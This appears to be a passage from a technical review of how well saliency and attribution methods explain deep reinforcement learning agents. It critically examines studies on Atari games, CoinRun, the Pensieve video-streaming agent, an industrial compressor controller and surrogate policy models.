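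Researchers still use the test, and sometimes draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, presents both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests as ways to evaluate explanations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied weight randomisation to a new image classifier and found that its maps changed greatly. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but that doesn't follow from the result.

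### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, brought weight randomisation to agents and added a test of whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. They trained networks that output Q-values for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time with a plain colour and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
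- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, with Q-values in place of logits.
- RISE covers the screen with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible.
- LIME for images divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a linear model to the results.
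- SARFA uses the formula from chess, with blurred or blackened circles in place of removed pieces.

None of these is a plain gradient, so the benchmark doesn't directly test gradient saliency on agents.

The randomisation test used 1,000 states per game. Most methods gave clearly different maps for the randomised networks. LIME's maps remained similar on one of the three measures, probably because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches regardless of the network, and that measure responds to the edges between patches.

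The blur method had a more serious problem. Its maps changed little when the output layer became random, although this layer turns what the network has detected into a preference for one action. A short calculation shows how that can happen. Let d be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and W the weights of the output layer, so that the Q-values change by Wd. If there are n actions and the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the average score is

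$$E\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\|Wd\|^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\sigma^2\,\|d\|^2 .$$

Averaged over random output weights, the score is therefore high wherever the blur changes the hidden layer's activations. An agent has only a few actions, so individual maps will vary around this average, but they will tend to highlight the same places.

Huber and colleagues found that the maps depended much more on the weights when they replaced the formula with the one from Occlusion Sensitivity, which uses only the chosen action. Switching from blurring to black circles made no real difference. They attribute the improvement to the focus on one action and consider it the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism. That may well be right, but the replacement formula also keeps the sign of the change, which squaring removes. Adebayo and colleagues had found that signs can change first when the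 weights become random. Testing a version that squares the change for the chosen action would show how much of the improvement comes from using one action and how much from keeping the sign.

The other test was an insertion metric, which starts with a fully covered screen and uncovers about 1.2% of the pixels at each step, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve of output against steps. The test needs no expert or planted hint because the agent's own output provides the answer.

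A Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action, so for an agent that outputs Q-values, it is unclear which quantity should recover as the input is uncovered. Huber and colleagues therefore ran the test twice, once on the Q-value of the chosen action and once on its advantage over the average action. If uncovering a score display raised all Q-values equally, it would restore the Q-value but not the advantage.

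Huber and colleagues covered the screen in two ways, with black and with random noise, after trying 4,918 combinations of settings on a small set of states to find good ones for each method. No method did well throughout. With black covering, Occlusion Sensitivity was very good on the Q-value and SARFA was best on the advantage, but both did very poorly with random noise. Both methods had used black patches to make their maps. When they switched Occlusion Sensitivity to grey patches and SARFA to a blur, both methods did much better with random noise, but with black covering they did only about as well as randomly drawn maps. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all five methods in their original settings on the advantage with random noise. Most of these results did not hold in Breakout, where LIME did best.

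The difference between the two outputs also appeared in the maps. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods frequently highlighted the score display, which is a good indicator of how the game is going but is irrelevant to where Pac-Man should turn. SARFA did not highlight it in any of the maps that Huber and colleagues examined. They recommend that researchers first decide whether to explain the value of the state or the choice of action, and which kind of missing information they care about, then choose a method to match.

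A low score on the insertion metric may reflect the agent's odd response to a half-covered screen, which never occurs in the game, rather than a bad map. Some agents assigned a higher value to a completely covered screen than to the real one.

A planted feature would avoid this, but Huber and colleagues explain why it is hard to plant one when testing an agent. A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, so a researcher can add a mark to one class and know that a perfect classifier of the altered pictures has to use it. An agent produces its own data as it plays, and it isn't clear how an artificial feature should affect a decision whose consequences come much later. Greydanus and colleagues avoided the difficulty by training their agents to imitate an expert, and Michaud and colleagues by training their reward networks on recorded rewards. In both cases, the networks with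 known answers learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

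## Experiments that change the game or the agent

Researchers can also test a saliency map on an ordinary agent that learned by trial and error. They change the game, the network or the training, and check whether the agent responds as the map suggests.

### Changing the screen and changing the game

A video game draws each screen from an internal state, such as the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks, and the agent's network turns the screen into an action. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that saliency methods alter the pixels without changing the game's state, so they produce screens that the game would never draw. The network did not train on such screens, and its output for them may have little to do with how it plays.

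The same two kinds of change are possible in the heater example. Typing a false temperature into the controller changes one number, while opening a window changes the room, the later readings and the cost of heating.

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions into three classes by what each intervention changes. A semantic concept here is something a person would name in the scene, such as a tunnel through the bricks.

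| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see but that alters the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for an intervention that unintentionally changes more than its target. How an intervention is classified depends on the claim being tested. Sliding all the bricks sideways preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle, so it is semantics-preserving for a claim about tunnels and fat-hand for a claim about that distance.

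Blurring and masking mostly distort the image. A claim such as "the agent aims at the tunnel" is about objects in the game, so Atrey and colleagues argue that researchers should test it by changing the game's state.

### Forty-six claims from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 equated the salient regions with what the agent focuses on. Forty (87%) also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence. None of the 21 claims based on gradient maps had such evidence. One of these was Wang and colleagues' claim that the value stream of their Enduro agent attends to the road.

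Seventeen of the 46 claims come from a single paper, so the 7% figure depends partly on that paper. Two of the 11 papers tested at least one of their claims.

In one of the two papers, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their agents were memorising. In Ms. Pac-Man, they added a pellet next to a route that the agent knew from training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangular formation of enemy ships. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. In the other paper, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They ran the agent several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. Any of these simple tests could have refuted the suspicion behind it.

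Other claims are worded so that no test could refute them. One paper interpreted a saliency map as showing that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show otherwise. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed template:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

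Suppose a researcher sees that the bricks are salient and infers that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The researcher can then move the tunnel and observe whether the saliency and the behaviour change. Any claim about the agent's representation is still an inference, because agents with different representations can behave alike.

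### Bricks, a score display and enemies

Atrey and colleagues used the template in three case studies with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set any part of the game's state. They used A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, to train agents for Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. For each altered state they computed gradient maps, blur-based maps and object maps, which are made by hiding one object at a time behind the background colour. They measured an object's saliency as the average saliency in a box around it.

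The first study was about the tunnel in Breakout. A ball that gets through a tunnel can hit the top rows of bricks from above, and researchers often cite tunnel-digging as a strategy that an agent discovered by itself. In one frame the tunnel was highly salient, as expected if the agent aimed at it. When Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they slid them to the right, it became more salient. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern around the tunnel still changed with its position. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location and that the agent does not aim at every possible tunnel.

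The second half of that conclusion goes beyond what they measured, because they recorded saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. They expected a fixed representation to give similar saliency in equivalent scenes, but the slope of a fixed function can vary a lot from state to state, as it does for the parcel robot's policy. Counting how often the agent hits the ball into a shifted tunnel would have tested the behaviour directly.

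In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The game is deterministic, so the agent may have memorised which action to take at each score, which would explain this. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 time steps, and compared the reward and the score's saliency with those in the original game. The table shows the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

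| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one value for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes reduced the reward by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern as before the changes. The map therefore could not be used to predict which change would reduce the reward most. Even the largest correlation for object maps, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variance.

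The main text describes only one of the four object-map correlations as statistically significant, but three have p-values below 0.001 in the appendix. I would not rely much on either, because the p-values assume that the 1,000 time steps are independent, but successive steps of a game are closely related.

The saliency map marked the score as important, and changing the score did make the agent play worse. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score, or whether freezing the score would hurt the agent's play more than randomizing it.

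In the third study, Atrey and colleagues started from the maps, where enemies near the player seemed more salient. This suggested that the agent might have learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. With object maps, the correlations between distance and saliency after these moves ranged from −0.063 to 0.039 for the five enemies, and none was significant.

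The blur maps show more clearly why interventions are needed. During ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The pattern observers had noticed in these maps was real, but distance apparently didn't cause it. The paper reports no correlation for the blur maps either, which fits the intervention results better than those from ordinary play. As with the tunnel, the researchers measured saliency, not whether the agent fled.

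These experiments covered two deterministic games and one training algorithm at its default settings, so they show that saliency can mislead in these ways, but not how often it does. Atrey and colleagues chose the agents arbitrarily because they were mainly interested in the method, and they recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses rather than to explain behaviour. They also acknowledge that an agent may divide the screen differently from a person. If a network responds to anything that moves in a certain corridor, the average saliency in a box around each "enemy" measures a concept that the network doesn't use.

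### Editing the features behind a value function

One way to avoid this mismatch is to look for the features that the network itself computes. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does this for an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. The coin is the only reward, so V estimates the discounted probability of completing the level.

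They attributed V to the activations of a hidden layer instead of to pixels. If a is the vector of activations and F stands for the rest of the network, so that V = F(a), the score of activation k is

$$a_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha .$$

This is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, so the scores add up to V − F(0). Hilton and colleagues then used non-negative matrix factorisation to find the few weighted combinations of channels that contributed most to V. They labelled each combination using the game images that activated it most strongly. Some responded to coins, some to saws and others to enemies moving left.

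With these labels, they could trace odd values to specific mistakes. In one frame, V rose from 95% to 98% for one time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, V fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a saw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that it could no longer use one feature. If v is the feature's direction in the space of activations, the matrix

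$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes the component along v, since Pv = 0, and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer. If the "saw" feature really detects saws, the edited agent should run into saws more often and otherwise play as before. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
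|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made collisions with saws 34 times as common and had almost no effect on other failures. The second edit was less selective. Collisions with right-moving enemies rose about eightfold, possibly because enemies can change direction.

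Making the saws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points (last row), while removing the feature raised it by only 12.4, or 39% as much. Repeating the procedure increased this share to at most about 50% without damaging other abilities. The network must therefore also detect saws in ways that the attribution method did not find.

The edit also does not test whether the feature's contribution to V had the right size or sign. The policy and the value estimate share the edited layer, so the collisions show only that the agent's behaviour depends on the feature. Hilton and colleagues found some puzzling signs, such as a saw feature that had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it in the same frame. They suspect that correlated features are responsible. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if V should rise by 2% there,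 the network could add 1% for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. Both solutions would give the same predictions in ordinary levels but different attributions.

The same correlation makes a positive score for the coin hard to interpret, because an agent that goes for the coin and one that heads for the end of the level would both do well in training. Later experiments placed the coin at random to tell these two behaviors apart. Agents trained on ordinary levels, including the one Hilton and colleagues had published, usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

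### When the features were interpretable

Hilton and colleagues found clear features mainly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They thought using five such layers instead of 12 had helped most, because it concentrated the object detectors in one place. Training on many different levels was also essential. To measure its effect, they tried seven different numbers of levels and trained two agents with each. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the last column also averages over the two researchers.

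| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

In an agent trained on 100 levels, V rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Training performance did not reveal these problems, because all the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on.

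Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but not the basic graphics or the rules, which would explain why they found object detectors but little else interpretable. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Their judgments of interpretability were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other accepted 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the shape of V, and they stopped evaluating once the trend seemed clear.

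### Predicting the action from the scores

If an attribution map explains a decision, it should be possible to work out the decision from the map. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measurement. They compute a feature's attribution score for every action and let the feature vote for the action with the highest score:

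$$G_i(s) = \arg\max_a \, g_i(s,a).$$

If erasing a pellet to the west lowers the agent's probability of going west more than its probability of any other move, the pellet counts as a vote for west. The reconstructed action is the one with the most votes. In one version, only features within a certain distance of the player count. In the other, every feature counts, but its weight falls quickly with distance. The agreement score is the share of states in which the reconstructed action matches the agent's.

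Chen and colleagues limited the influence of distant features because some maps gave high scores to food on the far side of the maze. When they altered all the features at a given distance in 6,000 Pac-Man states, changes far from the player rarely altered the action.

The table shows agreement for votes weighted by distance. Occlusion erases one feature or object at a time, and SARFA is the method Puri and colleagues tested on chess.

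| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, from a grid of 0s and 1s | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, from the screen | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Space Invaders | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The difference is largest in the grid version of Pac-Man, where the gradient methods barely beat the 25% expected from picking one of the four directions at random. Each input is 1 if an object is present and 0 if not, so a gradient describes the effect of making a pellet slightly less present, much as it did for the heater's occupancy sensor, while occlusion removes the whole pellet.

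The advantage of occlusion is less clear on image-based games. With the best distance limit for each method, plain gradients score 0.38 in Space Invaders and occlusion scores 0.34. In Breakout, plain gradients score 0.44 and occlusion 0.46. These figures come from the appendix, and some differ by a few points from those in the main text. No method reconstructed even half of the agent's actions in these games.

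A low agreement score may reflect an overly simple voting rule rather than a bad map. The rule gives two pellets at the same distance equal votes even if one matters far more, and the Pac-Man results in the table use only the food, not the ghosts. A high score is more informative, but the votes could still favor the right action for the wrong reason.

Chen and colleagues also compared Pac-Man agents from four stages of training, which won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of their games. Votes from ghosts already matched the weakest agent's actions better than chance, so the researchers concluded that agents learn to survive before they learn to win. They did not test this conclusion by removing the ghosts.

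### Tracking saliency through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) uses saliency to measure how learning proceeds and tests some of its interpretations by intervention. The researchers calculate the share of total saliency that falls on each object's pixels and average it over 50 states. They use the same states throughout training, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes an output's value backward through the layers while keeping the total constant. They repeat the key analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring.

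The shares still depend partly on what the objects look like. In a version of Pong with a ball twice the normal size, the ball already had a larger share before the agent had learned anything. Comparing the same object across agents is therefore safer than comparing two objects within one agent.

The clearest test was in Breakout, where the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn action values, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had little effect on any of the agents.

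So the saliency shares correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable. Recolouring is a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' terms, but it lasted for whole games, and the researchers measured reward instead of another saliency map. The result does not show that the DQN agents used the arrangement of the bricks, since an unfamiliar brightness could disrupt a network in other ways. Recolouring the bricks evidently did not reduce the reward of the A2C and PPO agents, despite a saliency share of 20%.

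The researchers also varied the size of the replay buffer, which stores the past experience that DQN and QR-DQN repeatedly learn from. Larger buffers increased the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The pattern was weaker for QR-DQN, and each buffer size had only three agents.

In a modified Pong with two balls, the researchers changed which ball brought rewards. After training, they gave 20 agents of each type 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of the balls. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger saliency share, and swapping the colours did not change the preference. The reward therefore affects both saliency and behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that saliency identifies the cause of the choice, because the researchers did not alter a ball during play to see whether the agent's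 movement changed.

For some agents, a substantial share of the importance fell on a second ball that brought no reward, which the paper interprets as misplaced attention. But both balls start in the middle and move in the same horizontal direction and opposite vertical directions, so at first the position of one reveals the position of the other. The second ball may therefore have given the agents useful information about the first.

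The last intervention used a simulated arm that had to press one of four coloured buttons. The agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision, and the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons had a larger share of saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009 with 10 agents per group), but the difference was inconclusive with gradient maps. These agents scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, so the experiment compared agents that mostly had not learned the task with agents that had. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested more directly whether they had memorised the positions.

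The claims about the order of learning had no such test. In Pong, saliency shifted from the displayed scores to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agent's own paddle at about the time its play improved. In a task where the simulated arm had to park a remote-controlled car, saliency shifted from the arm's position to vision. These patterns are consistent across several agents, but testing whether the agents relied on those inputs at each stage would require hiding or altering them during training.

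## Case studies of controllers, robots and language models

Outside games, an agent's inputs usually have names and units, such as seconds of video or bars of pressure. Engineers can therefore compare a score with what they know about the system and easily notice if it is implausible, but they may also be tempted to accept a plausible score without testing it.

### A video player that chooses its bit rate

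Pensieve is an agent that sets the picture quality of a streamed video. The player downloads the video in four-second chunks, and before each chunk Pensieve picks one of six bit rates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A higher rate looks better but takes longer to download, and playback stalls if the buffer of downloaded video runs empty. The reward is the bit rate, minus a penalty for stalling, minus the size of any change from the previous rate. The state has 25 features: the seconds of video in the buffer, the previous bit rate, the number of chunks left, the size of the next chunk at each of the six rates, and the network throughput and download time for each of the last eight chunks.

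Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019), in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, ran the trained Pensieve agent on 142 recordings of network speed, which gave 6,816 decisions. They counted the decisions and found that Pensieve almost never chose 1,200 or 2,850 Kbps, although the network speed often suited those rates. On a simulated network with a constant speed of 1,200 Kbps, it alternated between other rates, averaging close to 1,200. Avoiding the two rates did little harm, since the reward fell no further short of the ideal at those network speeds than at others.

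To find out which inputs the agent used, they ran LIME's package for tabular data on every decision, with its default settings. LIME returns a coefficient b for each feature j and each bit rate a. Dethise and colleagues added up the absolute values over the six rates and divided by the total for all features:

$$w_j = \frac{\sum_a |b_{ja}|}{\sum_k \sum_a |b_{ka}|}.$$

The previous bit rate had an average weight of 0.377 over all decisions, the buffer 0.184 and the latest throughput 0.154. The next-highest average weight was 0.028.

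They then replaced the other 22 features with their averages over the test data and ran the agent again. Video quality hardly changed. This is a good test because it measures the reward over whole runs and hides all 22 features at once. The eight past throughputs carry similar information, so hiding them one at a time could have made each look dispensable even if the agent needed some of them.

The test used the same video in every run, so the chunk sizes varied only within that video, and their averages may have been good substitutes for the actual sizes. The sizes could matter more for an agent that has to handle many videos. Dethise and colleagues also didn't hide the top three features, or keep three random ones for comparison, so the test doesn't confirm the order of the top three. They suggest that a version with fewer inputs would be easier to train, which is plausible, but they didn't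 train one.

### A low weight between 16 and 20 seconds

Dethise and colleagues take a large weight to mean that small changes in a feature will probably change the decision, and a small weight to mean that even large changes probably won't. With its default settings, LIME measures neither, because it compares the quartile bin containing the state's value for that feature with the other three bins.

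This matters for their most detailed finding. They plotted the buffer's weight against its level and found four ranges with distinct weights: 0 to 12 seconds, 12 to 16, 16 to 20, and more than 20. They explained the pattern by the agent's strategy, which is to lower the bit rate when the buffer is nearly empty and raise it when the buffer is nearly full. They described 16 to 20 seconds as a "sweet spot" where the buffer has little effect on the decision.

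However, LIME's four default bins would also produce four ranges with a roughly constant weight in each, even for an agent whose behaviour changed smoothly with the buffer. If each range contains about a quarter of the 6,816 decisions, the edges probably come from the binning and not from the agent.

The low weight between 16 and 20 seconds could also come from the binning. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent only ever chooses between two rates, and that its probability of choosing the higher one rises steadily with the buffer. With a wide window, LIME's coefficients would be close to the differences in the last column:

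| Buffer | Average probability of the higher rate | Difference from the average of the other three bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 seconds | 0.1 | −0.47 |
| 12–16 seconds | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| 16–20 seconds | 0.5 | +0.07 |
| More than 20 seconds | 0.9 | +0.60 |

The third bin has a coefficient near zero because its probability, 0.5, is close to the average of the other three. But the buffer still has a large effect there, since the probability is 0.3 in the bin below and 0.9 in the bin above.

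A low weight at 18 seconds can therefore mean that the agent's choices there are close to its average choices, but not that the buffer is irrelevant. With four equal bins, the difference in the last column is always 4/3 times the distance from the overall average. If the coefficient is near zero at 18 seconds and large at 5 seconds, the agent's choices are near the average at 18 seconds but not at 5. Draining the buffer from 18 seconds to 5 would then change what the agent does, which is the opposite of what the "even large changes" interpretation implies.

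Throughput showed a similar pattern, with low weights between 1,000 and 1,600 Kbps. Dethise and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that the agent might assume a throughput in that range by default, but couldn't confirm it. A middle bin whose average is close to that of the other bins would also explain the low weights.

A gradient score would have a different problem with this agent. Pensieve gave one bit rate a probability above 0.95 in 77% of decisions, and its highest probability was below 0.5 in fewer than 1%. If only two rates compete, the softmax factor π(1 − π) is below 0.048 in the confident decisions, so an average of gradients would give much more weight to the less confident 23%.

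### Weights that always add up to 1

Dividing by the total hides how much the features matter overall. If the absolute coefficients of three features are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in one state and 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 in another, the normalised weights are the same, although no feature has much effect in the second state. A feature's weight can also change when only the other features' coefficients change. If the buffer's coefficients add up to 0.2 in two states, but the other features' coefficients add up to 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, the buffer's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2 even though its own effect is the same. This could explain some of the differences between the four buffer ranges.

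Taking absolute values hides whether a fuller buffer favours a higher or a lower rate. It also stops sampling noise from averaging out. If a feature has no effect, its LIME coefficient scatters around zero, but the absolute value is always positive. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ, the absolute value averages about 0.8τ for each bit rate.

The 22 lower-ranked features share 28.5% of the total weight, an average of about 1.3% each. Dethise and colleagues note that LIME can be noisy but don't estimate the noise, so much of this 28.5% may be noise, which is consistent with the hiding test.

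### A compressed-air controller

Many factories use a lot of electricity to compress air for their tools. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to control a tool manufacturer's compressors, using a simulation based on measurements from the plant. Its inputs are the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next few five-second steps, and the current output level of each compressor. On one representative day of recorded demand, the simulated agent used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

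Bezold and colleagues scored each input by the average size of the policy's gradient over 800 random states:

$$G_j = \frac{1}{800}\sum_{i=1}^{800}\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right|.$$

They did this for one setup with a single compressor and three with three compressors. Pressure had the highest score in all four, followed by the first forecast value, while the compressor levels scored low. They conclude that the policy relies mainly on pressure and the immediate forecast, and they take this as evidence that it is plausible and robust.

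They checked the ranking with SHAP. The results mostly matched, except in a three-compressor setup, where SHAP ranked the level of one compressor above the first forecast value. They also varied the forecast at several fixed pressures and plotted the agent's output. The output rose smoothly with one compressor but had sudden jumps with three, which they interpret as the agent switching on additional compressors.

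A gradient score can be very high near these jumps, but Bezold and colleagues do not report how often the controller operates near one. Their 800 states can't be used to estimate this, because they are random combinations of inputs and not states from its actual operation. The score may be unreliable even as an average over random states. Suppose a jump of 0.5 is spread over a thousandth of an input's range. The slope inside it is 500, which adds 0.5 to the true average. But 800 random states have a 45% chance of missing the jump, and each state that lands in it adds 0.625 to the estimate, so two researchers could get quite different scores from the same controller.

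Input scale also affects the ranking. In a plot for one of the setups, normalised pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast goes up to 1. If the forecast runs from 0 to 1, multiplying each gradient by its input's range would reduce pressure's score relative to the forecast's by 40%. This may partly explain why pressure was further ahead of the other inputs in the gradient scores than in SHAP, which compares outputs across whole ranges.

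Another possible cause of the compressor levels' low SHAP scores is that Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to the sum of the agent's outputs for all compressors. If a high level on compressor 1 makes the agent turn compressor 1 down and compressor 2 up by the same amount, the sum doesn't change and the input gets a score of zero. Yet one would expect the agent to use the levels precisely to decide how to divide the work among the compressors. Bezold and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs may be important despite their low scores, and recommend studying them further.

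They also computed SHAP scores for an agent after only five rounds of training, and compressor 1's level scored highest. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only if the agent has learned plausible control logic. But a barely trained agent may depend on that input, in which case the scores correctly describe a bad policy. A researcher who trusts scores only when they look plausible can't use them to discover that a controller is faulty.

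No run tested the controller with an input missing. Freezing the pressure reading for a simulated day, then doing the same for each compressor level, would have shown how much the controller depends on each input.

### Simple models of a whole policy

LIME fits a new linear model around each state. Researchers can instead fit one simple model, called a global surrogate, to the agent's behaviour everywhere. Its coefficients or rules are meant to describe the whole policy, so they don't explain why the agent chose an action in a particular state. Because a surrogate chooses actions, researchers can run it in the environment and measure its return, which isn't possible with a list of feature-importance scores.

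SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025 for tasks with two actions, fits a linear regression at the policy's decision boundaries. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to agents that choose among many actions in two Atari games. They reduce the screen to 16 features, compute their Shapley values in each state, and sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they pick the state whose Shapley values are closest to equidistant from the two cluster centres and record which action the agent would take there. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the results.

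Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of actions, so the surrogate has to describe the entire policy from 36 states. These states may not be at decision boundaries either, because a state can be halfway between two clusters of Shapley values without the agent being close to switching actions. Querying the agent for its action ensures that the state's label is correct, but not that the state is at a boundary.

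Qian and Zhao measured how often each surrogate chose the same action as the agent and how much reward it collected. A surrogate could do well on one measure and badly on the other. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression matched 82.9% of one agent's actions but collected little reward. In the racing game RoadRunner, a decision tree matched only 54.7% of another agent's actions but collected more reward than that agent.

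Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the boundary points and fitted surrogates to all the states the agent visited. They added LunarLander, in which the agent tries to land a spacecraft softly by firing its left, main or right engine, or none. The state is eight physical quantities, including height, speed and angle. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the return of the agent it imitates, for agents trained with three algorithms.

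| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression did poorly mostly because of how it codes the actions, so its results are weaker evidence against linear explanations than they seem. The regression predicts the action's number (1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine, 3 for the right) and rounds it. In a state where the agent is equally likely to fire the left or the right engine, the best prediction is 2, so the surrogate fires the main engine. Qian and colleagues call this use of regression "ill-posed". Logistic regression is also linear in the features, but it computes a separate score for each action and picks the highest. It kept 99.1% of the PPO agent's return.

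The linear coefficients are also a poor guide to importance. Vertical speed had the highest average SHAP score for all three agents, but in the PPO agent's linear surrogate, angular velocity had the largest coefficient (4.57, compared with −2.69 for vertical speed). In the DQN agent's surrogate, vertical speed had a coefficient of only −0.03. The features have different ranges, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable, and a surrogate that crashes the spacecraft is weak evidence about the agent.

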